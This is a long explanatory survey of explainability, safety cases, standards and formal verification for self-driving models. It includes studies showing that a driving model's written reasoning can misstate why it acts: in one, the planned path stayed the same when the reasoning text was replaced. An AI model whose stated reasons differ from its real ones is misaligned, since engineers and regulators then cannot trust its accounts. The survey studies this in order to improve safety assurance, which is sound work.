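A model whose reasoning explains its driving should also be able to tell which things in a scene matter. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 7,285 questions about real scenes. The questions distinguish objects that affect the car now, such as a green light, from those that could soon affect it, such as a pedestrian beside a crossing, and from irrelevant ones, such as a parked van. Some ask what the car would have done if the light had been red.

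Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model without special training for driving, did best of the 13 models, answering 70.6% of the questions correctly. Guessing would give 45.8%. Alpamayo-1.5, which builds on a model of the same family, scored 36.9%. Answers in the wrong format counted as errors, so a score below guessing doesn't necessarily mean the model misunderstood the scenes. Chembu and colleagues suspect that rewarding agreement between text and path taught Alpamayo to write sentences that suit ordinary driving, but made it worse at answering unusual questions. They base this on a comparison of three driving models and didn't retrain any of them.

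Among the 13 models, those that answered more questions correctly did not plan better paths. The correlation between answer accuracy and path error was about −0.1. This is a good reason not to judge a planner by how well it answers questions about traffic. The result doesn't show whether a model's text affects its path, because the correlation could be absent even if every model followed its own text closely.

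A small experiment in the same paper does address that question. In one scene, a car accelerates through a green light at an open junction. The researchers replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with several texts that called for different behaviour, including a cautious one about a pedestrian, and the path did not change. This need not contradict the other studies, because the text's influence seems to vary with the scene. The false "road is clear" sentence, for example, also had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. A single scene can't show how often the text has no effect.

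### Training for consistent reasoning

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, a Stanford-led team (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) tried to improve the reasoning through training. They first compared Alpamayo's output on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. The later version often planned better paths even where its text had stayed the same or become worse, so rewarding good driving did not reliably produce good explanations.

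Their own planner writes a description of the scene, a justification and a decision, then produces a path. The team trained a critic called Pinocchio to check five links in this chain:

1. Does the description match the camera image?
2. Does the justification follow from the description?
3. Does the decision follow from the justification?
4. Does the path carry out the decision?
5. Does the path fit the justification?

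During reinforcement learning, the planner received a reward for staying close to the human driver's path and for each link that the critic accepted:

$$\text{reward} = -\,\text{path error} + \sum_{\text{links}} \lambda \log c .$$

Here $c$ is the critic's estimated probability that a link is consistent, and $\lambda$ is the weight of that link. The logarithm is zero when $c$ is 1 and strongly negative when $c$ is close to 0. The formula omits a third reward, equal in weight to the other two, for correctly formatted text.

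The table shows results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training on scenes from the United States. The "expert text" planner received a reward when its reasoning agreed with reference reasoning, much as in Alpamayo's training.

| Training | Path error | Description matches image | Path fits justification | All five links consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.12 m | 48.0% | 43.2% | 27.7% |
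| Reward for path only | 4.17 m | 51.7% | 59.1% | 43.4% |
| Path and expert text | 4.28 m | 76.9% | 64.8% | 57.5% |
| Path and Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 69.2% | 71.1% | 61.4% |

Pinocchio gave the most consistent reasoning overall, but its path error was about 4% higher than with the path reward alone. It leads the expert-text planner by only 3.9 percentage points, and that planner described the scenes better. Google's Gemini model both labeled the critic's training data and judged the results, so part of the lead may reflect the criteria Gemini applies. In a check on 100 reasoning texts, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human judges on 87% to 95% of the links.

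The team also used Gemini to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 street scenes. The planner trained with Pinocchio recognised the hazard and responded to it correctly in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. With 66 scenes, that is about five successes instead of three, though Foutter and colleagues describe it as a 1.6-fold improvement.

Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary for faithful reasoning but doesn't prove it. Suppose a planner brakes because the road is shiny, and a pedestrian happens to be crossing. Its text describes the pedestrian, gives the pedestrian as the reason and states a decision to brake, which matches what the planner does. All five links are consistent, but the text is wrong about the cause. If the text were strictly faithful, changing "keep lane" to "turn right" in it would make the planned path turn right,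 whatever the images show. Foutter and colleagues consider it impractical to train for this directly, but an engineer can test a finished planner for it with the kind of edits used at KAIST and Uber.

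## What evidence does a safety case need, and can explanations supply it?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car detects pedestrians near a crossing in time to stop". Evidence establishes facts that people can trust, such as the results of a test. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the facts to the claim.

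An attribution map shows only that a particular method gave particular scores to the pixels of one image. To support the claim about crossings, an engineer also needs separate evidence that the scores are faithful, that the image is typical of those the car will encounter, and that a network that responds to a pedestrian also detects the pedestrian early enough.

### What the standards require

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, deals with malfunctions, such as a faulty memory chip that corrupts the camera picture. Engineers following it identify dangerous situations, assess the risk of each, use prescribed methods to avoid design errors, and show that the probability of random faults stays below a permitted limit (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024, *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*). Kuznietsov and colleagues point out that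 the standard was not developed with learned systems in mind. A network can learn to overlook pedestrians in low sun even when every chip and every line of code works as designed.

ISO 21448 covers that kind of danger, in which a function works as built but isn't good enough. It requires a numerical acceptance criterion or validation target for each hazard, though Kuznietsov and colleagues note that it doesn't define these criteria for AI. According to Fresz and colleagues, the standard also recommends analysing the interpretability of machine learning software to show that decisions rest on relevant data and not on artefacts, and engineers can make this analysis a pass-or-fail criterion. The source tags on the horse pictures and the hospital tags on the X-rays were such artefacts. However, a pass is hard to define. Almost all the experts whom Fresz and colleagues interviewed doubted that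 anyone can truly measure explainability.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is the first of these documents written specifically for AI in road vehicles. BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence* says its scope includes properties of AI systems, such as explainability, that a developer can use to build a convincing safety claim. ISO/PAS 8800 also requires an analysis of how AI errors arise and spread, and lists counterfactual analysis among its techniques. For example, low sun might expose a weakness in the detector, causing it to miss a pedestrian and the planner to fail to brake.

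UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, applies to the whole autonomous vehicle. It requires a safety case that addresses a long list of topics, and an independent assessment of that case. It does not prescribe any particular technology or set a pass mark for driving. A developer can include attribution maps in the safety case if she can argue that they support one of its claims.

The most detailed advice on building evidence for a network is the University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). It is not a standard, but it shows how to turn a general aim into requirements an engineer can test. For example, a car must not hit people at crossings, so when it is 50 metres from a crossing, its object detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. The network inside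 the detector must therefore draw a box around each pedestrian that is at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole person.

Every such requirement needs at least one verification activity, which can be a test or a mathematical proof. People sufficiently independent of the development team carry out the verification, using data the developers have never seen. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) works through a complete example for a pedestrian emergency-braking system and reports that the whole process produces 34 pieces of evidence. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) observes that the safety requirements in AMLAS always concern the network's performance and robustness.

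The AMLAS guidance on verification mentions interpretability in a note, and AMLAS uses notes only for clarification. The note suggests that experts may have to judge the explanations. In the accompanying example, clinical staff look at an eye-disease system's maps of the retina, without seeing its diagnosis, to check whether they can interpret the maps. This tests whether a map is plausible. However, the retina map is a step in the system's own calculation, so it is more likely to be faithful than an attribution map computed afterwards.

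### What vehicle rules require

In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, which take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). The rules come in two texts with the same technical basis. One is a UN Regulation that binds the countries applying it, which are likely to include the EU, Japan and South Korea. The other is a template that countries such as the United States and China can choose to adopt into their own law.

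Under both the UN Regulation and the Global Technical Regulation (GTR) on automated driving systems, the manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the manufacturer does this with a safety management system and a safety case, which the authorities review. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that the draft template set no numerical performance thresholds and required no specific technology.

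In its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the US road safety agency NHTSA lists the draft's requirements, which cover driving, interaction with users, safety management, testing, the safety case and monitoring after the vehicle goes into service. None of them requires an explanation of why a network produced a particular output. The manufacturer must supply information for interpreting the vehicle's data recorder, but this information explains what the recorded data mean, not why the network produced its output.

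The UN may go further. Its *Proposal to establish an informal working group* on AI in vehicles said that approval authorities lacked a frame of reference for auditing how companies develop such systems. According to a summary on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, the group's draft catalogue of risks includes "blackbox behaviour" and refers to ISO/PAS 8800, among other sources, for managing risks. In September 2026 the group was still redrafting its main document. A separate draft guide, UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), is meant to clarify what evidence satisfies the new driving rules.

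National and regional laws add little on this point:

- **EU:** Since 2022 the EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which rely on documentation, audits, tests and reporting. The EU's AI Act does demand transparency from high-risk AI systems, but those duties do not apply directly to type-approved vehicles. The European Commission has to take them into account when it writes future vehicle rules.
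- **UK:** The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. It gives the authorities powers to demand information and investigate incidents, but creates no general duty to explain a network's decisions.
- **US:** Manufacturers certify their own vehicles. As of May 2026, no federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force.

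A manufacturer can therefore put a driverless car on the road in any of these places without explaining the individual decisions of the car's network, if its other evidence is good enough.

### From 300 maps to a general claim

Suppose an engineer inspects attribution maps for 300 randomly chosen frames, and none of them shows the network relying on anything it shouldn't. If a share $q$ of all frames were faulty, and every fault were visible on its map, the chance of this clean result would be

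$$(1-q)^{300}.$$

For $q = 1\%$ the chance is 4.9%. The engineer can therefore say only that, with 95% confidence, fewer than about 1% of frames are faulty. For a model like Alpamayo, which can plan about 36,000 paths an hour, a 1% fault rate would mean about 360 faulty paths an hour. Few of them would lead to a crash, because most frames contain no danger, but the result does not prove that the model is safe.

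The true limit is probably higher, because maps don't reveal every fault. If the map of a faulty frame reveals the fault with probability $v$, the chance of 300 clean maps is $(1-qv)^{300}$, and the 95% limit on $q$ becomes roughly $1\%/v$. Up to 2% of frames could be faulty if maps reveal half of all faults, and up to 10% if they reveal a tenth. A blurred background like the one in Adebayo and colleagues' X-ray experiments may be almost invisible on a map, and when $v$ is close to zero, even a million clean maps provide very little evidence about how many frames are faulty.

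The frames must also be a random sample of the conditions the car is meant to drive in. Three hundred consecutive frames cover half a minute on one street, so they count as little more than one observation.

Adding more maps would lower the limit only slowly. To bring it down to one frame in a million, the engineer would need three million clean maps. The method Yang and colleagues used for the planner GenAD took 174 seconds per map, so computing that many one after another would take more than 16 years. Looking at each map for ten seconds would take a person another 8,300 hours.

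Road tests face the same arithmetic. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time, which gives

$$N = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

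A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

The two calculations have the same form, but the miles are better evidence than the maps. A safety case is about harm, and a fatal crash is impossible to overlook, so $v$ is 1 whatever the cause. A clean map shows at best that the network used sensible features in one frame, and the network could still have reacted too late. But a software update may change the network's behaviour, and miles driven with the old version then count for less. This is one reason regulators also expect simulations and track tests.

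In principle, explanations could reduce the amount of testing. One expert interviewed by Fresz and colleagues noted that conventional testing relies on a "Uniformity Hypothesis". Engineers divide all possible inputs into classes of similar cases, test a few from each class, and assume that the system handles the rest the same way. If a programmer has written the rule "brake when an obstacle is closer than 30 metres", tests at 10, 29 and 31 metres cover many other distances. With a network, nobody knows which pictures belong to the same class. If an explanation could show that a detector ignores the colour of people's clothes, a test with a pedestrian in red would also count for pedestrians in blue and black.

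Such an explanation would have to be faithful and hold for a whole class of pictures, and an attribution map does not hold for a whole class. Engineers can find differences between classes more directly by counting the errors in each. Kuznietsov and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues which found that detectors were more likely to miss pedestrians who were children or had darker skin, and comparing error rates is enough to reveal this.

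Missed pedestrians are a further problem for explanations that start from the network's output. Keser (2023), in *Real-Time Explainable Plausibility Verification for DNN-based Automotive Perception*, planned a checker that would examine each detection while the car is driving. He recognised that it could catch false detections but not missed objects, because only a detection triggers the check. To address this, he proposed building the checker into the network.

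### Does a safety case need causal explanations?

Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) argue in *Output Type Before Quality* that popular explanation methods often produce the wrong kind of evidence, however well they work. They derived 19 criteria for explanations from AMLAS, ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, and assigned them to seven stages of a vehicle's development and use, from identifying hazards to investigating incidents. For hazard identification, for example, an explanation should contain a directed path from a condition such as fog to dangerous behaviour.

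The researchers then judged whether six kinds of method could meet each criterion in principle. SHAP fails the criterion about paths because it returns a ranked list of features. A ranking might put brightness first and speed second, but it does not show what led to what, and a more accurate ranking would not either.

A structural causal model consists of variables, such as fog, detector confidence and the planned path, with an arrow from each cause to its effect and an equation for every variable that has causes. We can use it to calculate the average value of an outcome $Y$ if someone set a variable $X$ to a chosen value $x$, written $E[Y \mid do(X=x)]$. This can differ from $E[Y \mid X=x]$, the average in cases where $X$ happened to have that value. For example, cars with their wipers on may have more accidents because it is raining, but switching the wipers on in dry weather would not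 cause any.

The table shows how many of the 19 criteria each method satisfied, partly satisfied or failed. On the paper's scale, a satisfied criterion scores 2 points and a partly satisfied one scores 1, so the maximum is 38.

| Method | Satisfied | Partly | Failed | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 | 35 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 | 25 |
| Counterfactuals | 5 | 7 | 7 | 17 |
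| Written reasoning of a VLA | 3 | 9 | 7 | 15 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 | 7 |

For each stage, Priyadershi and colleagues compared the best causal method with the best of the other four:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{best causal score} - \text{best other score}}{\text{maximum score for the stage}}.$$

They call causal methods necessary for a stage if $\Delta$ is at least 30%, and three stages met this threshold. In hazard identification, the causal model scored 8 out of 8 and the best other method scored 3, so $\Delta$ was 62.5%. $\Delta$ was 50% in incident investigation, where the scores were 8 and 4, and in data management, where they were 6 and 3. In data management, engineers have to find out which conditions are missing from the training data.

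At the other four stages, causal methods had no advantage. SHAP and Grad-CAM were both admissible for verifying the finished model, and a VLA's written reasoning tied with the causal model for monitoring a car on the road. Collision warnings from map statistics would also belong to monitoring if the maps could be computed fast enough. Admissible means only that a method produces the right type of output, which can still be wrong.

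### Weak points of the NVIDIA study

Priyadershi and colleagues did all the scoring themselves. Their three verdicts would not change if any single score moved by one step, but misreading a standard could affect many scores at once. They plan to have two or three outside raters repeat the scoring, and promise to downgrade any verdict the raters contest. All four authors work for NVIDIA, but they are unlikely to have favoured its products, since the written reasoning of its driving models satisfied only three criteria.

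The result depends heavily on what "causal" means. When a standard requires a cause-and-effect chain, Priyadershi and colleagues interpret this as requiring the formal theory of interventions described above, and they acknowledge that other interpretations would give causal methods less of an advantage. Safety engineers have long used fault trees, diagrams that trace a dangerous event back to the failures that could produce it. An assessor might well accept a fault tree whose links are supported by test results, without a fitted causal model.

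The distinction between causal and other methods is also less sharp than the scores suggest. SHAP software commonly replaces some of a model's inputs and runs the model again, which is an intervention on the model. The result describes how the output depends on the inputs, but not how fog or low sun changes those inputs or what the car does next. It therefore covers one link of the chain that ISO/PAS 8800 describes. A causal model satisfies the criterion about paths even if its arrows point the wrong way, because the criterion requires only that the model have arrows.

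Researchers applied seven kinds of disturbance, at various strengths, to 1,996 real driving clips and measured how far the path planned by an NVIDIA model moved. They then used software to learn a causal model from these data ten times, each time with a different selection of clips. All ten causal models included links from brightness, darkness and image noise to the path, but none included links from fog, motion blur, rain or a blocked sensor. With a less strict statistical threshold, the software also found the link from fog, but still not the other three.

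All seven disturbances affected the path, and a plain comparison of disturbed and undisturbed clips detected every effect. Priyadershi and colleagues class this comparison as correlational evidence that can serve for screening, but that seems too modest. The disturbances were deliberate changes to the same clips, so the difference between versions measures a causal effect directly, as it did when the source tag was erased from a horse picture. The comparison doesn't show how fog changes the path, but an engineer wouldn't need to know that to support a claim such as "light fog does not move the path by more than half a metre".

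The researchers also tested whether software could infer from the car's behaviour which disturbance had caused it, as an accident investigator would have to. It was right in 30.4% of cases, slightly below the 30.8% it would have achieved by always naming the most common disturbance.

SHAP did not solve the problem either. Among failures where the path moved but the model's written reasoning stayed the same, SHAP ranked the true disturbance in its top five features in 52.9% of the cases examined. In one case, artificially bright images shifted the path as the car approached a stop signal. SHAP ranked brightness eighth, and the causal model pointed to a symptom instead of the cause. The test was not entirely fair to SHAP because it was applied to a separate model that predicted how far the path would move. That model accounted for only about 12% of the variation, so SHAP's explanations of it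 could not have been very informative.

The rubric is a good reason not to present a ranking of features as a causal chain, but it doesn't justify trusting a causal model that software has fitted to test data. Priyadershi and colleagues themselves call checking the content of such models the open challenge.

### A supporting role

Kuznietsov and colleagues are more optimistic about explanations. They reviewed the research on explainable AI for driving, 84 papers by Priyadershi and colleagues' count, and concluded that it is essential for making AI in cars safe and trustworthy. They distinguish five contributions:

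- interpretable design, in which people can follow the steps of the driving system itself;
- interpretable surrogate models, which are simpler models that imitate a complex one;
- interpretable monitoring, which checks the system while it is driving;
- auxiliary explanations, which the system provides alongside its normal output;
- interpretable validation, which uses explanations in testing the system.

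Kuznietsov and colleagues base their argument on what developers, regulators and, after an accident, courts need to know about the system. These needs are real, but that doesn't mean existing methods meet them. They also state that explainability alone cannot make a system trustworthy, and that safety assurance sets stricter conditions than general principles of trustworthy AI.

In early 2024, Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 people from Germany, Austria and Switzerland who knew both explainable AI and certification. Several had successfully used explanations to find errors, to check during development whether a model was plausible, or to understand their data better. They often chose SHAP because it was free and easy to use, even though they knew the criticisms of it and were sceptical about its reliability.

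The experts disagreed about the role of explanations in certification. Some expected them to matter very little, because authorities can set performance thresholds instead, or because no explanation of a complex system could be complete and robust enough. Others, especially those who had used explanations successfully, wanted to include them. They argued that certification exists to prevent harmful defects, so anything that helps developers find defects early serves this purpose. Even this group regarded explanations as a small piece of evidence alongside testing and other methods.

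Two interviewees raised a problem that standards have hardly dealt with. Certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets a standard's requirements, and they assume that the evidence is correct. An honest manufacturer knows whether it ran a test, but it can submit a false explanation without knowing it if the explanation method is not faithful to the network. A dishonest manufacturer can forge a test report, and it can also produce almost any explanation it likes. Either manufacturers would have to guarantee that their explanations are correct, which Fresz and colleagues consider hardly possible at present, or certifiers would need enough expertise to check how manufacturers produced them.

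The fifteen interviewees came from the researchers' own professional networks, so they are not a representative sample, and the interviews took place before ISO/PAS 8800 was published. Still, people who work on explainable AI have a strong incentive to see a large role for it, so their reservations deserve some weight.

Their position also suggests a legitimate way to use an explanation in a safety case. Suppose a pedestrian detector has passed its tests, but an attribution map highlights the painted stripes of crossings. This gives an assessor a specific reason to doubt that the results will hold on roads without crossings. The developer edits the stripes out of several thousand pictures, adds recordings from other roads, and measures the detection rate again. The safety case would present the new results as evidence for its claim about the detector's performance. The map would appear in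 the record of how the team looked for weaknesses, and the claim would not depend on whether the map was faithful to the network.

### What investigators learned from the Uber crash

Explanations might also be useful after an accident, when investigators have one case to understand and plenty of time. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. To understand the crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's recorded data.

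| Seconds before impact | Recorded event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects an object, and the software labels it a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser sensor, detects it, and the label changes to "other" |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The label switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The label changes to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | The label changes back to "other" |
| 1.2 | The label is "bicycle" again, the object is in the car's path, and a one-second delay begins |
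| 0.2 | The delay ends, the car begins to slow down, and an alarm sounds |

The sensors had detected Herzberg in good time. But whenever the software changed its label for her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it treated her as standing still or moving along the lane, not crossing it. Its designers had not planned for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. They had also added the one-second delay to keep the car from braking hard at false alarms, and had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

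An attribution map might have helped explain why the labels kept changing. Perhaps the shopping bags on the bicycle confused the classifier. But the decisions that allowed the changing labels to lead to a death were in ordinary code and in how Uber ran its tests, and no map of a network's input would have shown them. The investigators found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and they criticised Uber's safety procedures as inadequate.

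The log was so informative because the software was modular and kept a readable list of objects with their labels, positions and predicted paths. An end-to-end planner may have no such list. A VLA's log could include the sentence the model generated, but that sentence may have had little influence on the planned path.

Investigators could still learn a great deal by running the network again. They could remove the pedestrian from the images, move her a metre to the left or replace the written sentence, and see how the path changes. They would need the original images, the car's recent motion, the exact version of the network's weights and, for a model such as Alpamayo, the random numbers it started from when building the path. The new UN rules, as Sidley describes them, require a recorder for safety-related performance data, which need not include all of these. Without them, investigators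 will know which path the car planned but will have no reliable way to learn what would have changed it.

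## Can provable explanations or interpretable designs do better?

An investigator who reruns a network on an altered image learns what happens for that one alteration. Formal verification can cover infinitely many alterations at once, because it proves a statement about a whole set of inputs. An engineer supplies the network $f$, a set of inputs $\mathcal{X}$ and a set of forbidden outputs $\mathcal{S}$. A program called a verifier then tries to settle whether

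$$\forall x \in \mathcal{X}: \quad f(x) \notin \mathcal{S}.$$

The verifier proves the statement, finds a counterexample (an input in $\mathcal{X}$ with a forbidden output), or runs out of time. For a pedestrian detector, $\mathcal{X}$ might contain every version of one photograph in which no pixel's brightness has changed by more than 1%, and the forbidden output might be "no pedestrian". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest between verifiers.

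Verifiers work mainly by calculating bounds on a network's output. Suppose a network computes $f(x) = 1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, and its output must stay above 0.5. $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is at least 0 and $-x$ is at least −1, so the output is at least 0, which doesn't prove the requirement. The bound is too low because it combines a ReLU of 0 with an $x$ of 1, which can't occur together. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. If $x$ is at least 0, the ReLU equals $x$ and the output is exactly 1. If $x$ is negative, the ReLU is 0 and the output is $1 - x$, which is more than 1. The output is above 0.5 in both cases, which completes the proof.

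This procedure is called branch and bound. With $n$ undecided ReLUs, it can require up to $2^n$ cases. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. Verifiers for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete, which means that any statement they prove is true, but they may fail to prove a true statement.

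### Pixels that guarantee the output

A verified explanation is a set of pixels $A$ that guarantees the network's output as long as the other pixels change by no more than a chosen amount $\varepsilon$:

$$x'_i = x_i \text{ for } i \in A, \quad |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for } i \notin A \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; f(x') = f(x).$$

As *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) points out, the whole image always satisfies this condition, so researchers look for a minimal set of pixels, where removing any one would break the guarantee. The condition resembles the sufficiency test for attribution maps, but it holds for every allowed change instead of one baseline, so a verified explanation can't be unfaithful within those limits.

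Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, compute such sets one pixel at a time:

1. Rank the pixels by how much the network's confidence drops when each one is blackened or inverted, and start with the least sensitive.
2. Take the next pixel and ask the verifier whether the output could change if this pixel and all the pixels freed so far varied by up to $\varepsilon$.
3. If the verifier proves that it couldn't, free the pixel. Otherwise, keep it in the explanation.
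4. If the verifier found a counterexample, save it as a counterfactual for that pixel.
5. Repeat until every pixel is either free or kept.

A four-pixel picture shows why the order matters. Suppose a car brakes if the score $3x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3 + x_4$ exceeds 2.5. All four pixels are white (value 1), so the score is 8. Let $\varepsilon$ be 1, so a free pixel can take any value down to 0 (black).

| Order 1, 2, 3, 4 | Lowest possible score | Result | Order 4, 3, 2, 1 | Lowest possible score | Result |
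|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 5 | free | Pixel 4 | 7 | free |
| Pixel 2 | 3 | free | Pixel 3 | 5 | free |
| Pixel 3 | 1 | keep | Pixel 2 | 3 | free |
| Pixel 4 | 2 | keep | Pixel 1 | 0 | keep |

One order gives pixels 3 and 4 as the explanation, and the other gives pixel 1. The two explanations have no pixel in common, though both are minimal and both proofs are correct. Wu and colleagues call the free pixels "irrelevant", but pixel 1 is free in the left half of the table and has the largest weight in the formula. An engineer who took "irrelevant" literally would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use pixel 1.

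The result also depends on $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.5, the score could never fall below 4, so all four pixels would be free and the explanation would be empty.

### Traffic signs and taxiing aircraft

Wu, Wu and Barrett tested VeriX on a small network that recognises ten kinds of German traffic sign with 93.8% accuracy. Each picture has 1,024 pixels, and $\varepsilon$ was 0.5% of the brightness range. The table compares the averages per picture for VeriX, LIME and Anchors, a method that selects whole segments of the picture.

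| Method | Pixels in the explanation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 357 | 854 s |
| VeriX with random order | 384 | 814 s |
| LIME | 453 | 8 s |
| Anchors | 558 | 26 s |

The explanations concentrated on the contents of the signs, such as the arrow for "keep right". To check the Anchors explanations, the researchers laid the selected segments over 1,000 other pictures. Only 15 of 100 explanations preserved the network's output every time. This is a good reason to distrust Anchors, but the VeriX guarantee doesn't cover such large changes either. It covers changes of up to 0.5% of the brightness range, which is little more than one of the 256 levels in a typical digital image.

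A second application was a network that uses a camera on an aircraft's wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line of a taxiway. Its output is a distance, so the guarantee is that the estimate changes by no more than a set amount. With $\varepsilon$ at 5%, the explanations contained the centre line and a more distant line, but also some bare tarmac at the bottom of the image. Wu and colleagues think the network has to detect that no line is there. On an ordinary attribution map, an engineer might have mistaken the tarmac for a spurious feature.

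In a separate timing test with $\varepsilon$ at 3%, one explanation for this task took 115 seconds for a network with two layers of ten units. It took almost two and a half hours for a small convolutional network, and more than three and a half hours for a similar network on traffic signs.

*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces VeriX+, a faster version of the method. VeriX+ tests pixels in batches and divides a batch only if the verifier can't free all of it. It also orders the pixels by calculating how far changing each one within $\varepsilon$ could lower the network's score. For traffic signs with $\varepsilon$ at 1%, these changes reduced the average explanation from 569 pixels to 356 and the time from 1,898 seconds to 251.

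The size of an explanation can also help detect unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers. When the researchers gave photographs and traffic signs to a network trained on handwritten digits, the explanations were larger than for digits, and their size separated the unfamiliar pictures from the digits with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.98. However, distinguishing a traffic sign from a digit is easy. A classifier that used both explanation size and the network's confidence to detect wrong answers about traffic signs was right 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The method also takes four minutes per picture, which is too slow for a moving car.

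### What the proof leaves open

Fog or low sun changes most pixels by far more than 1%. It also changes the pixels in the explanation, which the guarantee requires to stay exactly the same. A verified explanation for a clear picture therefore proves nothing about the same street in fog.

A provable explanation could also miss the kind of fault that attribution maps have exposed, such as a classifier relying on a source tag to recognize horses. The proof covers only slight changes to the pixels, and erasing the tag changes them a great deal. If slight changes to the tag don't affect the output, the algorithm can leave the tag out of the explanation even though the classifier would fail if the tag were erased.

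Some researchers replace pixel changes with more realistic ones. One task in the competition uses indoor pictures taken by a moving camera. The best tools proved 93 of its 100 properties, but the camera movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. In another task, an image generator draws a vehicle ahead from just five inputs, the vehicle's distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The best tools proved 8 of the 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12. This approach covers much larger changes in appearance, but the proofs apply only to pictures the generator can draw, and nobody has proved that a generator can draw every foggy road.

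More basically, nobody has a formal definition of "pedestrian". To prove that a detector finds every pedestrian, a verifier would need $\mathcal{X}$ to be the set of all images containing a pedestrian. A formula for that set would itself be a perfect detector. Verifiers therefore start from a particular image and prove that the output stays the same for slightly altered versions of it. That output may be wrong, and VeriX produces an explanation either way. If the detector misses a pedestrian in the original image, the proof shows that it also misses them in the altered versions.

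### How large a network can be

The table shows what the winning program, α,β-CROWN, achieved on four of the competition's tasks in 2026.

| Task | Parameters | Proofs | Counterexamples | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Photographs, VGG16 network | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Small photographs, vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 200 |
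| Traffic signs, networks with binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 45 |

The VGG16 result is less impressive than it seems from the network's size, because some of the properties allow only one pixel to change. The difficulty of verification depends mainly on how many ReLUs could be either active or inactive under the allowed changes, not on the number of parameters.

The traffic-sign result would interest an engineer debugging the network. No program proved any of the 45 properties, but each of the 36 counterexamples is a picture, altered by at most 15 brightness levels per pixel, that changes the network's answer. The engineer can confirm the fault by running the network on that picture, without trusting the verifier.

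She can't check a proof so easily. On the vision transformers, a program called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, far more than the winner. ACT may be better at this task, but the organisers counted ten of its answers on other tasks as incorrect. The transformer task is also a poor test of reliability because its designers had removed most properties with known counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues say one long-term goal is to produce proofs that other software can check.

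Driving models are much larger. Alpamayo, with up to seven billion parameters, is about 50 times the size of VGG16. It is about 90,000 times the size of the transformers, which are a more relevant comparison because language models have the same basic design. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (November 2026) still said that verifiers "do not scale to state-of-the-art neural networks", despite rapid progress.

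Verified explanations are even harder to scale because they need many proofs for each picture. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) used networks of up to 17.2 million parameters and 230,000 ReLUs. On the largest, a standard explanation of one small photograph took more than seven hours. On a network with about a tenth as many ReLUs, the standard explanation took two and a half hours and contained 461 of the 1,024 pixels. The verifier found no counterexample for any of these pixels, and all 461 were included only because it ran out of time.

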